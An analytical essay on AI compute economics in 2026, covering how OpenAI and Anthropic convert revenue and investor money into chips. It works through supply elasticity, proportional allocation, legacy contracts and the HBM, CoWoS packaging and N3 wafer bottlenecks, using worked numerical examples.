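# Converting revenue into compute when AI chip supply is rationed

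## The path from revenue to running chips

AI labs build large AI models and sell access to them. Training models and running them for customers takes enormous amounts of computing, so the labs spend much of their revenue and their investors' money on specialised chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each take in tens of billions of dollars a year. In 2026, the lab that earns more will not necessarily get more computing power. Chips, memory and electricity are scarce, large buyers have claimed much of the supply years ahead, and a lab must go through several other companies to get working chips.

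In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, "compute" means the AI chips that a company can use and that are operating in data centres, weighted by how powerful they are. Chips in a warehouse or promised by contract for 2028 do not count.

### Where the dollar goes

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense, or about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). For the third quarter, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. If the two spending categories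 match, the share rose to almost 59 cents.

A lab's compute budget can be well above its revenue because investors also fund it. Epoch AI estimates from late-year projections that Anthropic had about $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, and investors covered the difference. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it.

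AI labs usually rent their chips from cloud companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 from SpaceX as well. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains that the labs are paying for reserved chip capacity, network bandwidth and storage, not the building that houses them. One provider can receive much of a lab's spending. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on accounts made public by the press, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

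The cloud company builds or leases the data centre, contracts for electricity, and buys the chips. It may buy chips from a designer such as Nvidia or AMD, or use its own design, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Either way, it must order early. The largest technology companies preorder Nvidia's chips years ahead, according to Axios.

Most chip designers own no factories. They pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and for AI chips that nearly always means TSMC in Taiwan. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the order of work: design, fabrication, packaging, then assembly into servers that slot into data-centre racks. The components that matter most, in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, are these:

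- logic wafers, the silicon discs that TSMC processes with its most advanced methods and that yield the processors;
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data;
- advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, which TSMC sells under the name CoWoS.

Every AI chip needs all three, and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025. No AI lab that rents its compute is on that list. When OpenAI or Anthropic doubles its cloud bill, TSMC receives a new order only if one of the companies in between decides that the new demand will last.

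Only a modest part of the money spent on "AI infrastructure" reaches the manufacturers whose output is hardest to expand. Epoch AI estimated that producing the four designers' chips in 2025 cost roughly $53 billion, including wafers, packaging, memory and final assembly, but not networking, cooling, power equipment, buildings or land. By comparison, the industry's capital spending is hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

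### Labs that deal further up the chain

The labs have begun to shorten this route. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where Anthropic's payments go in one large arrangement. Anthropic signed a five-year lease for the chips with a special-purpose company, AI XPV Platform, which buys and owns the racks of Google TPUs using debt, for which lenders committed $34.5 billion. Broadcom, which supplies TPU systems, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the buildings, and Fluidstack leases five data-centre sites from separate project companies. Developers such as TeraWulf provide the land, permits and power connection, and Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent. The arrangement gives Anthropic the use of more than a gigawatt of chips without owning the racks or the buildings.

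When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it planned to invest $50 billion in infrastructure, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders advance the money first, and revenue from customers repays it over the following years. Revenue therefore covers this quarter's rent and also gives lenders evidence that the rent will keep being paid, so a fast-growing lab can commit to far more compute than its current income would cover.

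Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic started signing leases under its Anthropic Direct programme, in which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. OpenAI and Anthropic are also moving into chip design. OpenAI has a chip called Jalapeño, and *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) describes its AI-assisted development. According to *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026), Anthropic is co-designing a chip for running its models, with Samsung as the reported manufacturer. A lab with its own design can bargain directly with a foundry, but it still needs wafers, memory and packaging.

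### Renters and owners

Google designs its own chips, owns most of the data-centre hardware it uses, and held perhaps a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company, and its TPUs are cheap to run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) roughly estimates that these two savings make Google's compute more than 50 per cent cheaper than renting comparable Nvidia chips, which would give Google more than twice as much compute per dollar as a lab that rents them.

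Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's leading models, can use only part of the company's compute. About half serves Google Cloud, whose customers include Anthropic, and advertising and search use some of the rest. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind could use 46 per cent of Google's operating chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 32 to 67 per cent. Meta, which also owns most of its compute, divides it between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. For both labs, the parent company's management sets the compute budget, and there is no separate revenue figure that would predict it. How much compute revenue can buy therefore matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to pay for their compute on the market.

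### Counting compute

Analysts count compute in three units. The most direct is the H100-equivalent, which expresses every chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

Labs seldom publish chip counts, but they are more willing to disclose how many gigawatts of power their data centres can draw. How many chips that power can run depends on the type of chip. Including its share of the server, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to be equivalent to 1,210 H100s. The estimate also depends on whether the reported figure is the power reaching the computers or the power entering the site, which can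 be 10 to 70 per cent higher because of cooling and electrical losses.

Dollars are the third unit. The number of chips rented equals the annual rate of rental spending divided by the hourly price of an H100-equivalent and by the 8,760 hours in a year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI used a rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour, which gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

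All three units are available for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, again from Epoch AI, and they disagree about how far apart the two companies were:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending over 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.4 |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 |

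Spending is totaled over the year, while capacity is measured on its last day, so a company that added most of its chips in the autumn, as Anthropic may have, would show low spending relative to its capacity. Anthropic also uses many Trainium and TPU chips, which cost less than Nvidia's, so it got more capacity per dollar. But Trainium2 does less computing per watt, which is why Anthropic is slightly further behind in H100-equivalents than in gigawatts. All of these numbers are uncertain. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors about a competitor, the chip counts are derived mostly from the power figures and so don't independently confirm them, and the uncertainty ranges for the two companies' chips overlap.

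Even a perfect count of H100-equivalents would measure only peak arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the year, while its capacity to serve AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. Two fleets with the same H100-equivalent count may differ a good deal in how many customers they can serve.

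Dollar figures are also an imperfect measure of a cloud company's available compute. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, but some of that goes to leases and power contracts for capacity that does not exist yet (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

### Leads and rationing

A revenue lead is the ratio of one lab's revenue to a rival's over the same period. Fast-growing companies usually quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion and Anthropic's was reportedly $65 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That gave Anthropic a revenue lead of about 1.6. By late November, the figures were $81 billion against roughly $70 billion, a lead of less than 1.2, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).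 A compute lead is the ratio of one lab's usable compute to a rival's at the same date. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had a compute lead over Anthropic of about 1.5, measured in H100-equivalents.

Whether a lead in revenue becomes a lead in compute depends partly on how suppliers sell. In an ordinary market, a shortage drives the price up until the buyers who value the goods least drop out. Under rationing, the seller keeps the price below that level and decides whom to serve and how much each buyer gets. AI labs ration their own customers' usage in a similar way. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that he expected prices to rise eventually, but that for the moment companies preferred limits so that everybody could still use the product.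 Subscribers could not raise their limits by offering to pay double for the same plan. A lab can likewise be unable to get more chips by offering its suppliers a higher price.

At each stage of the chain, then, there are three things to ask about an extra dollar.

1. *How much more compute does it buy?* The rental price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026, by Epoch AI's account. A lab that doubled its spending while paying 30 per cent more per hour would get 54 per cent more compute.
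2. *How late does the compute arrive?* Even a finished chip takes time to install. Epoch AI allows between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to operation, and a chip that nobody has made yet, for a building that nobody has built, takes far longer.
3. *Does it come at a rival's expense?* If two labs both double their compute, each can train larger models and neither has gained on the other. The extra chips may also come from outside the contest altogether, since the leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

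### From compute back to revenue

These questions matter more because labs also use compute to develop better models. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Researchers use the chips to test ideas, and the ideas that work improve the models. Better models bring in more revenue, which can pay for more chips. If each step works, a lab that gets ahead early may keep extending its lead.

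The middle link is weaker than it looks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Doubling compute with the same labour speeds up progress by about 37 per cent, and a lab would need 4.7 times as much compute to double the pace through compute alone. The formula's exponents are assumptions, and extra chips may increase both labour and compute, since AI systems now supply some of the labour. A lab still needs both researchers and chips, because researchers come up with the experiments worth running and need chips to find out which of their ideas work.

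The loop has not protected every leader so far. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and finished the year with more compute, but by the following summer Anthropic had the higher revenue run rate. Scarcity might make such reversals easier, because a leader that cannot find more chips must pay higher prices or wait while its rivals keep their existing capacity. It might also make them harder, if the leader uses its income to contract for the next several years of supply before anyone else can.

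## What an extra dollar buys under open bidding and under rationing

A lab with more money than its rivals gets more compute only if suppliers respond to the money, by producing more or by selling to whoever pays most. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to show how much the compute a lab can buy depends on whether it faces open bidding or rationing. Their budgets, shares and elasticities are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab.

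### When every buyer spends more

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by one per cent. The simplest assumption is that it stays the same at every price. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, make this assumption in a model of AI and jobs. In their model, the supply of compute is

X = κp^e

where X is the quantity of compute, p its price, e the elasticity and κ the scale of the existing infrastructure. Total spending is price times quantity, or κp^(1+e). If spending grows by a factor g and κ does not change, then

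- the price grows by g^(1/(1+e));
- the quantity grows by g^(e/(1+e)).

If the elasticity of supply is 0.25 and buyers together double their spending, quantity grows by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 per cent. Price rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 74 per cent, so most of the extra money goes into higher prices.

| Supply elasticity (illustrative) | Quantity after spending doubles | Price after spending doubles |
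|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.26 |

The memory market in 2026 looks like the upper rows. In March, *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, predicted that revenue from DRAM, the memory used in HBM stacks, would grow 151 per cent over the year while prices rose 125 per cent. The amount of memory sold would then grow by only about 12 per cent, which would imply an elasticity of roughly 0.13. In the second quarter, DRAM revenue rose 59.5 per cent in three months while shipments grew only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

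The 0.13 is not a proper estimate, because factories that manufacturers had already started would have supplied some of the extra memory even at the old price. To isolate the response to price, economists look for changes in demand that are unrelated to production costs. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI's effect on electricity markets, uses changes in electricity demand caused by the weather. Any single elasticity for AI compute is a guess without a similar source of demand changes for chips.

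A constant elasticity is also only an approximation, partly because κ grows. World compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year that Li measured, mostly through new factories, better chips and wafers taken from other products. If κ grows by a factor h, the price is multiplied by (g/h)^(1/(1+e)), so it falls whenever spending grows more slowly than κ. With h at 2.6 and an elasticity of 0.25, tripling spending raises the price by about 12 per cent, but doubling spending lowers it by about 19 per cent.

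Another problem is that the elasticity depends on how fast buyers want to expand. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, treats small purchases as having a roughly constant unit cost, while the world as a whole faces sharply rising costs. In its cost formula, the cost of the last unit rises in proportion to

(1 + ax)^(χ−1)

where x is the new compute as a fraction of the existing stock, a sets the scale of the bottlenecks and χ sets how steeply costs climb. *GATE* takes χ to be greater than 2. With a at 1 and χ at 3, adding 10 per cent to the stock makes the last unit 21 per cent dearer than it would be in a tiny order, and doubling the stock makes it four times as dear. Supply is very elastic for small additions, but for large ones the elasticity falls towards 1/(χ−1), or 0.5 here. An elasticity that fits an ordinary year would therefore be too optimistic for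 a sudden rush.

AI buyers can also get more chips without any increase in total production, by outbidding everyone else. Pant expected a shift of wafers towards memory for AI servers to cut demand from smartphones and PCs by 7 per cent, measured in gigabytes. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that high memory prices would destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028. If total output has elasticity t, AI takes a share s of it, and other users cut their purchases by d per cent for each one per cent rise in price, the elasticity of supply to AI is

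(t + (1 − s)d) / s.

If t is 0.1 and d is 0.3, AI's supply elasticity is 0.7 when AI uses 40 per cent of output, and doubling AI spending buys 33 per cent more chips. When AI uses 85 per cent, the elasticity is only 0.17 and the same doubling buys 11 per cent more, because there are fewer chips going to phones and laptops for AI buyers to bid away.

Sometimes paying more does not increase supply. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, gives the example of gallium, a metal that accounts for so little of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price barely changes the cost of the chip. But if manufacturers cannot get an input like this at all, they cannot make the product at any price, and the elasticity is zero until the input arrives.

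### Who gets a fixed supply

When output cannot grow, bidding still determines who gets it. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (2026) models big electricity users competing for a limited supply of grid equipment. Once the equipment limit binds, changing the price mainly changes which users get connected, while the total connected stays about the same.

A standard rule for dividing a fixed capacity by bids is proportional allocation, also known as the Kelly mechanism, and *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (2019) sets it out. Each buyer names a sum of money. The price per unit is the total of these sums divided by the capacity, and each buyer gets its own sum divided by that price. A buyer's share of the capacity therefore equals its share of the spending. For Lab A and Lab B,

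compute of A / compute of B = spending of A / spending of B.

Neither the capacity nor the elasticity appears in the equation, so inelastic supply limits how much compute both labs get but doesn't change the ratio between them. If Lab A spends $20 billion and Lab B $10 billion, Lab A gets twice as much compute whether chips are scarce or plentiful. If both double their budgets when the elasticity is 0.25, and they are the only buyers, each gets 15 per cent more and the ratio stays at two to one.

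This is almost an accounting identity, since buyers who pay the same price must get compute in proportion to what they spend. When they pay different prices, the ratio becomes

(spending of A / spending of B) × (price B pays / price A pays).

Compute prices can vary widely. Dwarkesh reports in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, about twice the spot price per hour. Labs pay more for large, secure clusters, where they can protect their models and keep the chips busy. A lab that pays twice its rival's price must spend twice as much to get the same amount of compute.

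The rule can also fail when capacity comes in large blocks. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) presents a family of allocation rules that runs from the Kelly mechanism to a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If a cloud company auctions one large cluster and will not split it, a lab that bids $51 million a month gets the whole cluster, and a lab that bids $49 million gets nothing.

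### Revenue and spending

These results concern money that labs spend on compute, which may differ greatly from revenue. A lab's compute spending is

φR + F

where R is its revenue, φ the fraction of revenue that it spends on compute, and F the investors' money that it spends on compute. Suppose Lab A earns $20 billion, Lab B earns $10 billion, and each puts half of its revenue into compute. Lab A spends $10 billion against $5 billion. If investors give Lab B another $5 billion for compute, the two labs spend the same amount, and Lab A's two-to-one revenue lead buys no compute lead at all.

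Investors' money covered more than half of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue that year but only 2.4 times its cloud spending, and outside funding can explain some of the difference between those ratios.

Growth in spending is a better guide than funding announcements to how much compute a lab is buying, because a lab may not yet have spent the money it raised. Anthropic still held $131 billion in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If those rates continued and the prices the two labs paid moved together, Anthropic's yearly compute purchases would grow by a third each year relative to OpenAI's, whatever the elasticity of supply.

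### Large buyers raise their own prices

A small lab can double its budget without moving the market much. A large lab's extra money raises the price of everything it buys, including what it would have bought anyway. Suppose supply cannot grow and nobody else changes their spending. A buyer with a share s of the market that doubles its budget raises total spending by a factor of 1 + s, so its compute grows by

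2 / (1 + s).

Doubling the budget multiplies a buyer's compute by 1.82 if it starts with a 10 per cent share, but by only 1.33 if it starts with a 50 per cent share. If supply responds to price with an elasticity of 0.25, the multipliers rise to 1.85 and 1.45.

The large buyer's compute still doubles relative to everyone else's, rising from 50 to 67 units out of 100 while theirs falls from 50 to 33. The small buyer's compute also doubles relative to everyone else's, rising from 10 units to 18 while theirs falls by about 9 per cent. More of the large buyer's relative gain comes from the reduction in its rivals' compute.

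Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. If OpenAI alone had doubled its spending from a 12.5 per cent share, with everything else unchanged, it would have had 1.78 times as much compute. But labs tend to expand together, so a lab's absolute growth depends on the combined share of everyone raising spending at the same time. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both doubled their spending from a combined 20 per cent share, each would have had 1.67 times as much compute. If buyers with half the market all double their budgets, each gets 1.33 times as much, however small its own share.

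A lab that understands this has a reason to bid less. Its last dollar buys only 1 − s times as much compute as its average dollar, or half as much if the lab has half the market. Researchers who study the Kelly mechanism distinguish buyers who take the price as given from buyers who anticipate their own effect on it and therefore bid less. As a result, the buyers who value capacity most may not get enough of it. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*, cite a well-known result that in simple cases the loss is at most a quarter of the value of the best division. They also show that the loss can be far larger when buyers do not know how much others value the resource.

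The assumption that rivals keep their spending the same is the most likely to fail. If Lab B fears Lab A's growing fleet and matches its budget, both pay more and neither gains compute relative to the other.

### Old allocations and open bids

Suppose a supplier has 100 units of compute, sells them at $1 each and assigns 40 to Lab A and 60 to Lab B. Lab A then doubles its budget from $40 to $80, while Lab B's stays at $60. Under open bidding, the price rises to $1.40 and Lab A gets 57 units. If the supplier keeps both the price and the allocation, Lab A still gets 40 units and has $40 that it cannot spend on compute.

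Under both open bidding and rationing, each lab's share of compute matches its share of spending. With open bidding, a lab's spending determines how much compute it gets, but under rationing a lab can spend only as much as its chip allocation allows. So the fact that the biggest spender has the most chips doesn't show that it got them by spending more.

Most markets for compute mix the two. Let a fraction k of capacity be under old contracts, with the rest open to bids. If Lab A has a share c of the old contracts and makes a share b of the spending on the open part, its share of all compute is

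kc + (1 − k)b.

Suppose old contracts cover a share k of capacity, where k is 0.8, and give Lab A 40 per cent of that share and Lab B 60 per cent. Lab A outspends Lab B two to one on the rest and gets two-thirds of it. Lab A's total share is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.667, or about 45 per cent, against 55 per cent for Lab B. At that spending ratio, Lab A would match Lab B only if k fell to 0.625. With k at 0.8, Lab A would have to outspend Lab B nine to one on the open part to match it, and if k were above 0.83, Lab A could buy every open unit and still be behind.

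Lab A can end up with less compute than Lab B even if it spends more in total. Suppose the old contracts cost $1 per unit and open capacity costs $3. Lab A pays $32 for its 32 contracted units and $40 for 13.3 more, so it spends $72 and gets about 45 units. Lab B pays $48 for its 48 contracted units and $20 for 6.7 more, so it spends $68 and gets about 55. If the two labs had bid the same totals for all 100 units, the price would have been $1.40 and Lab A would have had about 51. The old contracts are therefore worth about six units to Lab B. The $3 price also makes compute look scarcer than it is, because the labs spend $60 of their $140 on a fifth of the supply.

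In practice, k can be high. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* described memory suppliers as locking in most of their capacity through long-term agreements. In January, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) reported that American cloud companies were locking in capacity and forcing other buyers to accept higher prices. It forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 55 to 60 per cent in a single quarter. A memory contract may therefore guarantee a buyer's quantity without protecting the buyer from price increases.

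Growth in capacity is one of two things that weaken the effect of old contracts. If total capacity grows 2.6-fold and all the new capacity is open to bids, contracts that covered 80 per cent of the old total cover only 31 per cent of the new one. Lab A, still outspending Lab B two to one on the open part, would then have 58 per cent of the compute. To stay ahead, Lab B needs contracts for capacity that does not exist yet, which is one reason labs commit to spending revenue they have not yet earned.

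Resale can also let Lab A buy its way to a lead. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some developers have put their spare capacity back on the market. If Lab B can rent out its contracted chips for $3 a unit, using them itself means giving up that $3, whatever it originally paid. It may decide to rent them to Lab A instead, in which case the contract makes Lab B richer without giving it more compute. This works only if the contract allows resale and Lab B is willing to supply a competitor.

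### Who collects the scarcity rent

A scarcity rent is the part of a payment that exceeds what a supplier needed to bring the product to market. With a constant elasticity e, Esposito and Zhang's cost function implies that production costs are a fraction e/(1+e) of revenue and rent is the remaining 1/(1+e). At an elasticity of 0.25, producers spend 20 cents of each dollar on production and keep 80 cents as rent. Some of this rent pays for factories and research that they financed earlier, so their true profit is smaller.

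Open bidding gives the rent to the supplier. When Lab A bid an extra $40 for the fixed supply of 100 units, the supplier's income rose from $100 to $140, although it produced nothing more. Under rationing, the supplier gives up that $40. Lab B gains most, because it keeps 17 units it would have lost to Lab A's higher bid. Lab A keeps its $40 but would rather have had the compute. Suppliers may have good commercial reasons to forgo the money, such as keeping customers they will need when the shortage ends.

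In 2026 the memory makers took their share of the rent through higher prices. An August forecast from Gartner (2026) shows memory revenue rising from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, and its share of all semiconductor revenue rising from 27 to 54 per cent. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia also earns a relatively high margin on its chips, which account for most AI hardware spending. A cloud company that buys chips for less than the market would bear can collect some of the rent by charging labs the going rate, so cheap chips from Nvidia do not necessarily mean cheap compute for OpenAI.

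Labs can also collect rents from their own customers. Dwarkesh points out that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while a lab's compute grows about threefold. If both continued, revenue per unit of compute would have to rise about 3.3-fold every year. A lab could achieve some of this by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers. The rest would have to come from earning more on each of those chips, and the lab keeps that gain only if its models are well ahead of the alternatives. If several labs have similar models, they bid against each other for chips and the gain passes to suppliers.

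Dwarkesh thinks much of it will pass to them. If an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it might rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price when he wrote. He acknowledges that people who bet on scarcity have often lost, because high prices lead producers to find more of a material and users to need less, but he replies that compute supply is much less elastic than the supply of metals. That seems right for the next year or two, when the factories and their equipment are largely settled, but the argument is weaker over ten years.

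Inelastic supply makes prices fall as sharply as they rise. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". A Chinese news agency's summary of that reporting, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), says rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. It attributes the drop to new American export controls, which left extra chips in the domestic market, and to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which reduced demand.

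A small surplus can cause a fall that large. If contracts cover 90 of every 100 units, five unsold units increase the open supply from 10 to 15. If spending stays the same, the open price falls by a third. Not every price fell. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said prices for the large clusters used to train models were still rising.

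Old contracts are worth having only while they are cheaper than new ones. Eugene Cheah, who runs the start-up Featherless AI, leased Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20 per cent below October's average rent. A competitor that signed a similar lease at the October average pays 25 per cent more for the same chips.

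## Wafers, memory and packaging as limits on chip output

Processors, memory and packaging come from different kinds of production line, so a single supply elasticity for compute hides differences between them. When buyers bid more for AI chips, the supply of one input can grow a lot while another barely grows, and the input that grows least limits how many chips the extra money buys.

### The scarcest input

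Let W be the number of processors that the available wafers yield, H the supply of HBM, h the amount of HBM in each chip, and P the number of chips that the packaging lines can complete. Then

chips = min(W, H/h, P)

and output equals the smallest of the three. Suppose a year's wafers yield 10 million processors, there is enough HBM for 8 million chips, and the packaging lines can handle 9 million. The industry makes 8 million chips and has 2 million processors left over. Buying more wafers only adds to the leftovers. Buying more HBM does add chips, but a 25 per cent increase in HBM raises output by only 12.5 per cent, because packaging becomes the limit at 9 million.

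The rule applies to each chip designer as well as to the whole industry. Suppose Designer A has wafers for 6 million chips and HBM for 4 million, while Designer B has wafers for 4 million and HBM for 6 million. Together they have enough of both inputs for 10 million chips, but they can make only 8 million unless they trade. Designer A will correctly report a memory shortage, and Designer B will correctly report a wafer shortage.

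Chip designers choose how much memory to put in each chip, and the amount has been rising. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a 50 per cent increase from Nvidia's Blackwell chips to their successors, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. With a fixed supply of HBM, a designer that adds 50 per cent more memory to each chip can build only two-thirds as many. The newer chips are more powerful, so total compute falls by less than the chip count does, and may rise.

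Working servers also depend on parts and equipment that the formula leaves out. Each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as in the previous generation. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chairman C.C. Wei said that the machines that test finished chips were in short supply. So were power-management chips, which factories make with much older methods and which AI data centres use in large numbers. A shortage of any of these can limit output for a while.

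### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI estimated the share of the world supply of wafers, memory and packaging that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used for the chips they produced in 2025. It inferred the number of chips mainly from the companies' revenue and added the stocks that Nvidia and AMD were building up. It then calculated how much of each input those chips required, using each chip model's size, memory and manufacturing yield, and divided the totals by world supply.

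TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. Epoch AI therefore compared 2025 chips with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and with HBM from roughly November 2024 to November 2025.

| Input | World supply for 2025's chips | Share that the four designers used |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
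| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

The wafer share comes to about 400,000 wafers. Most of the uncertainty comes from the chip counts and technical specifications, which the companies do not publish. Epoch AI also left out the parts Google and Amazon hold in stock, so its estimate probably understates what those two companies used.

Epoch AI takes the gap between the shares as a sign that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chips in 2025. The shares alone cannot prove this, because HBM and CoWoS have few large uses outside AI, so the four designers might have taken over 90 per cent of both even in a glut. The shares do show how much a designer could gain by outbidding other industries. It could in principle gain many more advanced wafers, since 88 per cent go elsewhere, but it could get almost no extra HBM except by outbidding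 another AI chip designer.

The evidence that memory was short is more direct. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three major HBM suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the bottleneck will last through 2027. Apart from the four American designers, China had been the largest source of demand. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls restricted the trade. By the second half of 2025, the four American designers were taking nearly all the world's HBM, and Nvidia's share had risen from about 45 per cent in early 2024 to over 75 per cent.

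TSMC's packaging capacity grew much faster than its wafer capacity. The company does not publish its packaging capacity, but according to the outside estimates that Epoch AI uses, it was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That is nearly a fivefold increase in two years, or about 120 per cent a year. For wafers, an analyst on the July call cited a TSMC chart in which the combined capacity of its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes grows by about 25 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, which is equivalent to 56 per cent over two years.

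Packaging started from a small base and needs less capital than wafer production. TSMC planned to put 70 to 80 per cent of its 2026 capital budget into advanced manufacturing processes, and 10 to 20 per cent into packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. It can also send packaging work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor, but no other company can take over a 3-nanometre wafer halfway through production.

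Slow growth in wafer production did little to limit AI chip output while AI used about an eighth of the wafers. AI chip designers could double their wafer supply by taking another eighth from the makers of phones, PCs and other products, even if total production did not grow.

### The move to N3 in 2026

Most AI chips of 2025 came from TSMC's 4- and 5-nanometre lines. In 2026 nearly all the main designs moved to its 3-nanometre family, N3, at about the same time: Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400. Nvidia also uses N3 for the general-purpose processors and network switches in its Rubin racks. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel already depended on N3 for phone and PC chips.

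Chiam and colleagues forecast in March 2026 that AI, including supporting processors and network chips, would take just under 60 per cent of N3 output that year and 86 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's 12 per cent is not directly comparable because it counts only AI chips and covers a wider range of processes, so AI's share of all advanced wafers did not jump from 12 to 60 per cent in a year.

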